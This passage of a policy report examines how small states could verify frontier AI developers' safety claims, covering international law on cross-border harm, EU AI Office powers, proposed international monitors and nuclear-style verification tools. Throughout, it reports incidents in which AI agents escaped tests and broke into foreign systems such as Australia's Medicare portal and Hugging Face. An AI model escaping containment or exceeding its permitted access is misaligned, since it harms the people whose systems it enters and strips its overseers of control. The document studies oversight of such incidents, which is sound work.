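The findings are much less useful. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of their two models had the weaker safeguards, so a government could not use the findings to choose between them. Both models are far behind today's leading ones, and neither exercise whose languages were published tested a developer's claim about a frontier system. NAAIMES's guide leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These make up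 most of what an affected state needs to know about a dual-use system. UK AISI says the network will focus on agents next.

Governments have promised to share more. The signatories of the Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch government, agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and create a public repository, and recognised that NAAIMES could help make results accessible to countries in other regions. In September 2026, leaders including those of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova had asked for countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation", in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The limit to "non-sensitive" findings is a problem because a finding that a model can break into a common type of hospital system is extremely sensitive, and the countries whose hospitals use that system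 need it most.

### Options for a state with little capacity

A state without its own testing institute can rely on another country's, share one with its neighbours, send observers to other people's tests, or hire a verifier itself.

| Option | What the state gains | What it still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely on another state's institute | Expert results at almost no cost | Control over what the institute tests and when it shares the results |
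| Pool expertise regionally | Enough staff to repeat tests; attention to shared languages and systems | Speed, and agreement on priorities |
| Send observers | Training, and a first-hand view of how the testers work | Any say over the design; often the ability to repeat the test |
| Commission a verifier | Its own questions, and first sight of the answers | Access, unless the developer agrees; staff who can judge the work |

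Relying on another country's institute is the only option most small states could use immediately. It works best if the institute is outside the developer's home state and publishes enough detail for others to question its findings. Britain's AISI comes closest to meeting these conditions, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's testing, any country depending on Britain had no test either.

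Europe was able to check the MAX by pooling resources through EASA, which serves many countries. If EASA's 20 experts worked on the aircraft full time, the review took about 33 person-years, which few small states could have spared. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, since shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing them. East African countries could share Kiswahili speakers and test the payment systems their citizens depend on. They would still need access to the models, though a developer would find it harder to ignore a group than any one of its members.

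Observers are easy to arrange and can make a finding more believable. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Indonesian investigators read the flight recorder in their own laboratory with Australian, Singaporean and American representatives taking part, which would have made it hard for anyone to tamper with the data unnoticed. But Indonesia was in charge of that investigation. A state that only observes someone else's test may lend credibility to conclusions it had no chance to influence.

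Ethiopia came closer to commissioning the analysis. It led the investigation of the second crash, asked EASA for help with the recorders, and had them read at the French investigators' facilities in Paris. A state can evidently borrow equipment and expertise without giving up control. But Ethiopia was leading an inquiry into a crash on its own territory, an advantage that an affected state usually lacks with AI. A government investigating an AI agent would need the developer's logs, and a small state might struggle to afford even a basic audit.

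A verifier's independence depends as much on who controls the resources for a test as on who designs it. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. A state that hires a verifier should therefore get guaranteed access to the model for as long as it is in use, the right to publish, and copies of the logs. Otherwise it may have to start again when the developer releases a new version.

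Most small states could sensibly rely on two foreign institutes for expensive tests of dangerous abilities, preferably institutes that use different tests and whose governments have different interests. They and their neighbours could then pay for tests involving local languages and infrastructure, which foreign institutes are unlikely to cover. Commissioning a verifier makes most sense after an incident, when the state has its own server logs to compare with the developer's account.

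## What can an affected state lawfully demand?

An affected state can make demands of the developer's home state or of the developer itself. Its claims against the home state rest on international law, which gives small and large states the same rights but few ways to enforce them. Its power over the developer comes from its own laws and depends on how much the developer wants to do business there.

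### What one state owes another

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in the US state of Washington. The United States brought a claim against Canada, which agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It required the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and required Canada to make sure that it did.

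The Corfu Channel case arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 people died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. More generally, the court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

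The court also recognised that Britain could hardly gather direct proof in a place that Albania controlled, so it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A state harmed by an AI agent could make the same argument, because the best evidence would be on the developer's computers.

The home state's duty, which lawyers call "due diligence", is to make a proper effort, so harm alone doesn't mean the state breached it. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, describes the standard as the care expected of a good government. The required care rises with the danger of the activity and the wealth of the state, and governments have to keep up with new technology.

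The duty covers private companies. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

A home state also can't simply reply that its own laws gave it no power to act. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which attacked American merchant ships for the Confederacy. Britain later argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to change inadequate laws. The United States argued for the stricter standard, under which a more powerful state owes greater diligence. A foreign government could now quote that argument to Washington, which relies on a voluntary accord with its AI companies.

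### The 2001 articles on preventing harm

In 2001 the International Law Commission turned the general duty into draft articles on hazardous activities. The articles call the home state the "State of origin". The table shows the main steps and what each might mean for an AI model.

| Step | What the home state must do | A possible AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad before authorising the activity | Test whether a model can attack systems that other countries use |
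| Notification | Send affected states the assessment and the technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for their response | Share test reports before release |
| Consultation | Seek agreement on preventive measures | Discuss a delay, or early access for foreign defenders |
| Emergency notice | Warn affected states without delay and give them all relevant information available | Report that an agent has entered foreign computers |

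The home state may leave the risk assessment to the company, but an authority named by the state must review it, and the state must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

Consultation must be a genuine attempt to reach agreement, but it does not give the affected state a veto. If the talks fail, the home state may still authorise the activity, provided it takes the affected state's interests into account. During the talks, the affected state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension.

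Article 11 is probably the most useful for AI, because it applies when a state has not been notified. That state can ask the home state to reconsider whether it has a duty to notify, but must explain in writing why it has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm. According to the International Law Commission, a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. If the home state still sees no such duty, it must give written reasons, and the other state can then insist on consultations. A published AISI test or a developer's system card could supply the grounds for a request.

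The home state may withhold information that is vital to national security, or that is an industrial secret or protected intellectual property. But it must provide as much information as it can, which might include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. The United States could easily justify refusing to share a model's weights or a working jailbreak under this exception, but it would be much harder to justify refusing to tell a country that the model can break into that country's payment system.

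Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), either state can call for an impartial fact-finding commission if the two can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute. They would have to consider the commission's findings in good faith, but the findings would not bind them. In a dispute about an AI developer's claims, this would amount to a form of third-party verification.

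### Do the articles reach AI?

The articles are not binding in themselves, even for a chemical plant. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju (2023), their special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. No treaty has followed, and the International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists none.

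Some of the rules may still bind states as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. The International Court of Justice has strongly supported the basic duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. In 2010 it also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border. The six-month waiting period has a much weaker claim to be customary law, and it would be hard to apply to AI because a new version of a model can be ready for testing in less time than that. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

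A bigger obstacle is that the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. In the International Law Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

By this reasoning, the articles probably don't cover a person who uses a model to attack a foreign bank, because the harm depends on that person's decision. The same goes for somebody who uses a model to make a pathogen, even though the disease would spread physically.

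An agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers is more like the accidental explosion. Nobody chose to attack the hospital, and the injuries to patients would be physical. The home state could reply that training software is not a physical activity in the way smelting metal is. The commentary gives that reply some support, since it requires consequences that arise "in response to a natural law". But the International Law Commission adopted the limit to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, and it declined to list the covered activities partly because technology would soon make a list out of date. An affected state therefore has a reasonable argument that escaped agents are covered, although no court appears to have considered it.

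The harm must also be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably fail this test if, as officials said, the portal held only aggregate statistics. But the articles cover future risks as well as past harm, including a low probability of disaster. After the break-ins of 2026, a home state could hardly claim that another was unforeseeable.

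### Due diligence in cyberspace

The Corfu Channel rule is broader because it isn't limited to physical harm. But governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace.

France and the Netherlands are among the states that say the duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. On this view, the duty covers everything that happens on a state's territory, including on its servers, so cyberspace doesn't need a separate rule. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation that would support a general duty of due diligence. Britain and Israel have also doubted that there is a binding rule for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but they listed this among voluntary norms. Sceptics argue that states would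 not have called the norm voluntary if they had thought it was already law.

Those who accept a binding duty still disagree about how much it requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of international lawyers, supports a duty for a state to stop cyber operations it knows about if they have serious consequences for another state, but not a general duty to monitor networks or prevent future operations.

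This narrower duty would have been little use against the Medicare breach, which OpenAI itself took about eight weeks to discover. A duty to prevent harm would be more useful, because it could require the home state to make developers contain their tests. The objection that such a duty would push governments to watch everybody's internet traffic is a good one against a duty to stop all hacking, but a government could set containment rules for a few large AI companies without monitoring the public.

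The United States, the main home state of AI developers, does not currently accept the duty that a claim against it would rely on. It was not among the Paris signatories, who, according to the Dutch government, recognised that legal frameworks should clarify accountability "including where harm crosses borders".

### How a large market creates leverage

A state can regulate what companies sell on its territory without first settling these arguments. A developer that wants customers there has to accept the state's conditions. Australia's planned regulator, which could penalise companies that refuse independent checks, would depend on this leverage.

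A fine based on worldwide turnover is more likely to drive a developer out of a market where it earns little. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $50 billion a year and a state fines it 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. If the developer earned $10 billion a year in that state, the fine would equal about eight weeks of local sales, and the developer would probably stay. If it earned only $20 million a year there, the fine would equal 75 years of local sales, and the developer would do better to leave.

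The European Union's market is large enough for the threat to work. Before 2 August 2026, its AI Office could deal with the developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Since then, the European Commission has been able to use four main powers through that office:

- It can require documents and other information. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.
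- If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give access and how the Commission selects experts.
- It can demand measures to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
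- It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

These powers address some weaknesses in voluntary verification, because the Commission chooses the experts and the developer can't lawfully refuse them.

### How the EU has used its powers

Two days before the European Commission's new powers began, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their summer incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another asked more than 30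 companies about copyright and training data.

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, so it would not have to rely only on developers' statements. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews reporting that both companies had by then supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

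On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even a state with the legal power to demand information can't get records that the developer doesn't have.

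The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced formal proceedings, imposed a fine or said that it had used its power to evaluate a model, although some press reports already called the process an investigation.

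The companies may also have a good defence. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the summer's incidents. But a Commission official told the press that the rules do apply once a model escapes testing and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

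Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This may be easier to defend, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. But that duty applies to companies whose models are on the EU market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. The Commission's case would be strongest for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe.

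Even a successful case could have political repercussions. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tensions. A smaller market would be more vulnerable to American retaliation.

### A small state and a model it cannot buy

Suppose officials in a country of two million people read published test results showing that a new American model can take over hospital networks like theirs. The developer offers the model only to selected American customers. The country has no agreement with the United States about AI, and no harm has occurred yet.

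| What the state wants | What it can request | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence about the risk | The home state's assessment, using the published test as grounds | Records held by its own hospitals and network operators |
| A test of the model | Access from the developer, or results from AISI or another foreign institute | Nothing, while the developer has no business there |
| A delay or stronger safeguards | Consultations with the home state | Better security at its own hospitals |
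| Prompt warning of a break-in | An agreed contact with the home state and the developer | Incident reports from its own hospitals |
| Compensation after harm | Arbitration, or a settlement with the home state or developer | Payment from any assets the developer has there, if a local court orders it |

The affected state should probably begin with a written request modelled on Article 11. It would not have to prove that the articles are binding, and it would learn something even from a refusal with reasons. Its case would be stronger if it could name the vulnerable software and the hospitals that use it. Sensible domestic rules for AI testing would also help, because one factor in the articles' balance of interests is the standard that the affected state applies to similar activities.

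If the developer sells an older model in the country, the state could make disclosure about the new one a condition of those sales. The disclosure would have to be less burdensome to the developer than leaving the market. A short report on known risks to hospital software might be realistic, but a right to inspect the developer's laboratory probably would not be.

The state might also benefit from the EU's powers. If the Commission required a safer testing environment, people outside Europe would be safer too. But the small state could not make the Commission open a case or share its confidential files. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop an American company from using it internally.

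If an agent did break into a hospital, the affected state could investigate a crime under its own law. But the people and logs it needed would be in the United States, so it would depend on American cooperation. The International Law Commission's articles would require the developer's home state to give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens have. To get compensation, the victims would still have to show that the developer was legally at fault.

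The state might have no court where it could bring a claim against the United States itself. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Unless a treaty between the two countries gave the court jurisdiction, the United States would have to agree to the case, as Canada agreed to arbitrate over the smelter.

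Small states can still ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, as Vanuatu and its allies did on climate change. The court could then say, without American consent, whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI agents. The opinion would not be binding, and the climate opinion took more than two years.

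## What international monitors have been proposed?

A state that gets no answer from a foreign developer might have more success through a body that many states run jointly. Since 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed five main kinds of international monitor.

| Design | Who belongs | What it can see | What makes it act | What follows a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
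| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Published research, and whatever other experts volunteer | A yearly report or an urgent topic | Nothing, because it sets no rules |
| Testing network | Government AI institutes | Models that developers publish or share | Members agree on a joint test | Nothing |
| Certifier of national regulators | Governments that join | Each country's AI laws and how its regulator enforces them | An audit of the country | The country loses its certificate, and members restrict trade with it |
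| Inspectorate | Governments, which open their developers to inspection | Declarations, data centres and models | A developer passes a threshold, or its records don't add up | A report to member governments, which decide what to do |
| Treaty body that limits development | The United States, China and others that sign | Where AI chips are, what they run, and some research | Evidence of training or research beyond the limits | Sanctions, and possibly force |

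Only the first two exist, and neither can make a developer hand over anything.

### The United Nations panel

UN member states agreed in 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Under the General Assembly's resolution, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research and write a yearly summary that must not tell governments what to do.

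By September 2026 the panel had issued its first single-topic brief. According to Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited outside experts, including people at AI laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work.

The UN panel can't determine whether OpenAI's account of a breach is true, because the evidence is on OpenAI's computers. But its findings could support an affected state's request for notification under the International Law Commission's articles. For example, if the panel found that current models can take over hospital networks, a home state would find it hard to dismiss that as vague apprehension.

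The testing network, NAAIMES, produces new evidence through its joint tests, but it depends on the same voluntary access as its members.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The 2023 paper *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would deal with countries rather than directly with developers. Member states would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, and each would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator to enforce them. The organisation would then audit each country's rules and enforcement, and certify the country if they were good enough.

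Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A government that wanted its companies to sell abroad would therefore have a reason to regulate them properly.

The plan borrows from aviation and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of aviation and leaves national authorities to oversee the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere are more cautious about doing business with those countries.

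Foreign inspectors would never need to see a model's weights, because the home state's regulator would do the inspecting. That would make the plan easier for developers and their governments to accept. But an affected state that wanted a finding about the model would get one only about the regulator. An audit of the US aviation regulator, for example, could have found competent staff and sound laws and still have missed the 737 MAX software that caused two crashes.

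The trade penalty also works badly against the United States, the country that matters most. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban products that use American AI, including many that their own businesses depend on, and Washington might reasonably doubt that they would. The threat would be much more believable against a country with a small AI industry that needed foreign chips and customers.

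### Inspectors and limits on training

OpenAI's leaders called for an international inspectorate in a May 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An international authority would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or resources, such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. The post suggested that companies begin voluntarily and that individual countries follow, but it did not settle what would happen to a country that refused.

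*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Its members would track AI chips, verify what the chips ran, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

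The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example, which needed 289 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would reach that limit in just under three days. A yearly inspection would be useless, so monitoring would have to be almost continuous.

Limits on training have the advantage of also covering models that a developer never releases. But a ban this strict would also prevent many useful models. Whether it is justified depends largely on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to be catastrophic. A government worried mainly about agents breaking into its computers could get much of what it needs from rules on containment and prompt reporting.

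### Which nuclear safeguards would work for AI?

The IAEA uses many separate tools, though people often argue about an "IAEA for AI" as a single proposal. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 such tools, without arguing for or against creating a new agency. The table below applies the same approach to six of the best-known tools.

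| Tool | Nuclear use | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | States report their nuclear material and facilities | Developers report chips, models and training runs | Well, once somebody can require them |
| Material accounting | Inspectors check that no material is missing | Inspectors count chips and check what they ran | Well for the count, less well for the use |
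| Seals | A broken seal shows that someone opened a container | Seals on server racks and cables | Partly, since nobody has to move a chip to copy a model |
| Environmental sampling | Swabs pick up tiny particles from past work | None for training | Badly |
| Satellite images | Analysts look for undeclared sites | Analysts look for large data centres and signs of heavy power use | Partly, since images don't show what the chips compute |
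| Special inspections | Inspectors ask to visit a suspicious site | Inspectors visit a developer after an incident | Well in law, but files can vanish before the visit |

Material accounting rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If it has only 511, then 9 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the IAEA treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb. The gap might be a measurement error, a persistent problem at plants that handle powders and liquids.

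Chips are easier to count because each is a separate object. A data centre that starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000 should have 115,000. If 1,000 are missing, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 29 days at the same speed per chip as before, but would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The missing chips should therefore worry inspectors more under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations than under one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

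An inventory count can reveal that plutonium has been diverted to a bomb, because the material is missing from the store. A count would not reveal that a chip had spent a month on forbidden training, because the chip would still be in its rack. An AI inspectorate would therefore need compute accounting, which covers what the chips did as well as how many there are.

Environmental sampling has no real equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface to find out how far somebody enriched uranium there, sometimes years earlier. In 2003, IAEA samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that the government had not declared. Iran blamed contaminated equipment from abroad, and later evidence tended to support this for most of the particles. Training a model leaves no such residue once the developer has deleted the files and logs. The closest equivalent is the record that an agent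 leaves on a victim's server, which the developer doesn't control. Australia had that kind of evidence about the Medicare portal, but it would not have revealed the model's existence before the breach.

The IAEA's experience with special inspections is also discouraging. In 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. A waste site stays where it is, but an AI developer could delete a model in minutes, so an inspectorate would need rules that require developers to keep logs long before anyone asks for them.

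### What could start without a treaty

Krawec rated how soon three less familiar tools could work for AI. She gave the lowest rating to a list of all the hardware in a data centre, because no international body has the power to demand one. She suggests that developers send such lists to the monitor in confidence, as states do with nuclear declarations.

Voluntary reporting got a middling rating. States can report more to the IAEA, and more often, than their agreements require. Developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, and could add incident reports and detailed results of attempts to break their safeguards. But a developer can leave out anything it wants to hide.

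Krawec thought a shared database of public information was the most feasible option. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries by hand, which can take as little as five minutes a day. Researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or developer. It would be useful to small states, since even the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. But a database of public information would not have revealed the Medicare breach in the three months before OpenAI disclosed it.

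The IAEA combines these tools, comparing states' declarations with inspectors' findings and other sources, and Krawec recommends the same for AI. If satellite images showed a data centre that was missing from a developer's declaration, inspectors could at least ask about it.

The biggest problem with copying the IAEA is that it would exempt the countries other states are most worried about from full inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to inspectors, but the five nuclear powers it recognises open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. Under an exact copy of the nuclear system, either country could also veto a Security Council response to its own violation.

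### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for stronger oversight of the most advanced models. It launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission.

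The leaders made three requests, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
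- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's wording is much weaker than that comparison suggests, because a body that enables verification might only train national testers or publish methods. Some press accounts overstated the proposal, including cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, which described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. The leaders did not ask for either power.

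They also set no deadline, defined no threshold and proposed no penalty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and creates no agency, and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. Testing before deployment would also come too late if an internal model had already escaped from a test.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He is probably right about the timing. But his alternative depends on two governments, and a country such as Kenya can't make either prosecute anyone. Other governments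 could still work on an institution while Europe enforced its existing laws.

The appeal remains open to other leaders. The Finnish foreign ministry says nearly 30 countries now support a joint statement, which appears to be this appeal. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

### Who signed the Paris declaration?

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a declaration signed by companies as well as governments. The number of governments is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

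Six is more likely to be right. According to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Japan declined to join, and its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to commit to a particular approach. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part but did not sign.

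The likely explanation is that the Dutch government listed every country that took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) relays the French presidency's list of the leaders who attended, and their countries, together with France, are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. It is less clear whether Britain or Sierra Leone signed than whether Japan did. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, describes the meeting without mentioning a signature.

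Canada's list also has ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch list has nine, leaving out Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit reports that the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

The meeting added promises from developers but only one new government, France. The other five governments on Canada's list had already backed the September appeal. Most of the governments that backed the appeal, including Germany, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, are not on the list.

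### What did the Paris signatories promise?

Governments, researchers and developers made three main commitments: to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, to accept that everyone who builds or oversees AI is responsible according to their role, and to share information and give early warning of serious incidents.

The details are often weaker than the headings, as the published texts of the two agreements show:

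| | September appeal | Paris declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent testing | Companies should have mandatory tests before deployment | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Evaluators' access | "Sufficient", with no definition | "Consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and sharing |
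| New institution | UN members should "explore creating" one | Signatories would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The words about existing practices matter most to a verifier because OpenAI could meet its Paris commitment on access while keeping all its restrictions on Apollo Research and Transluce.

The strongest language is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But a competent national authority sets or recognises those standards, so the promise adds little where the home state relies on a voluntary accord, as the United States does.

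Two other commitments go further than the September appeal. The developers' promise of shutdown mechanisms covers the stage before release, when the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches happened. Governments also agreed to offer secure channels for whistleblowers. If Canada or France opened one to people abroad, an employee in California could warn a foreign government directly, though that government could do little to protect the employee from dismissal.

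The published texts also differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but Canada's copy leaves it out. This may be an editing mistake, and the commitments don't depend on the word.

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. The French presidency argues that the declaration is the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. That does not answer the criticism, because a company that breaks its commitment faces no penalty. An affected state could still use the text to ask OpenAI to describe its shutdown mechanism and have a verifier test it. A refusal would be easier to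 criticise now that the company has signed.

### The United States, China and Britain's G20 plan

A monitor without the United States and China would have no direct authority over most of the leading developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign.

US and Chinese officials also held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no arrangement for verifying it. Talks like these can reduce misunderstandings during a crisis, but they give neither side a way to check what the other says, and other countries learn only what the two governments choose to share.

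Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Politico reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the proposed deal the "Manchester Compact" and set out four principles, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

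- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

G20 members have not agreed to these aims. Burnham has not said who would choose the independent experts, what they could see, or what would happen to a developer that refused them access. AISI is due to publish more detail on new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

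The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long. At OpenAI's recent pace, developers may have released several more generations of models by the summit.

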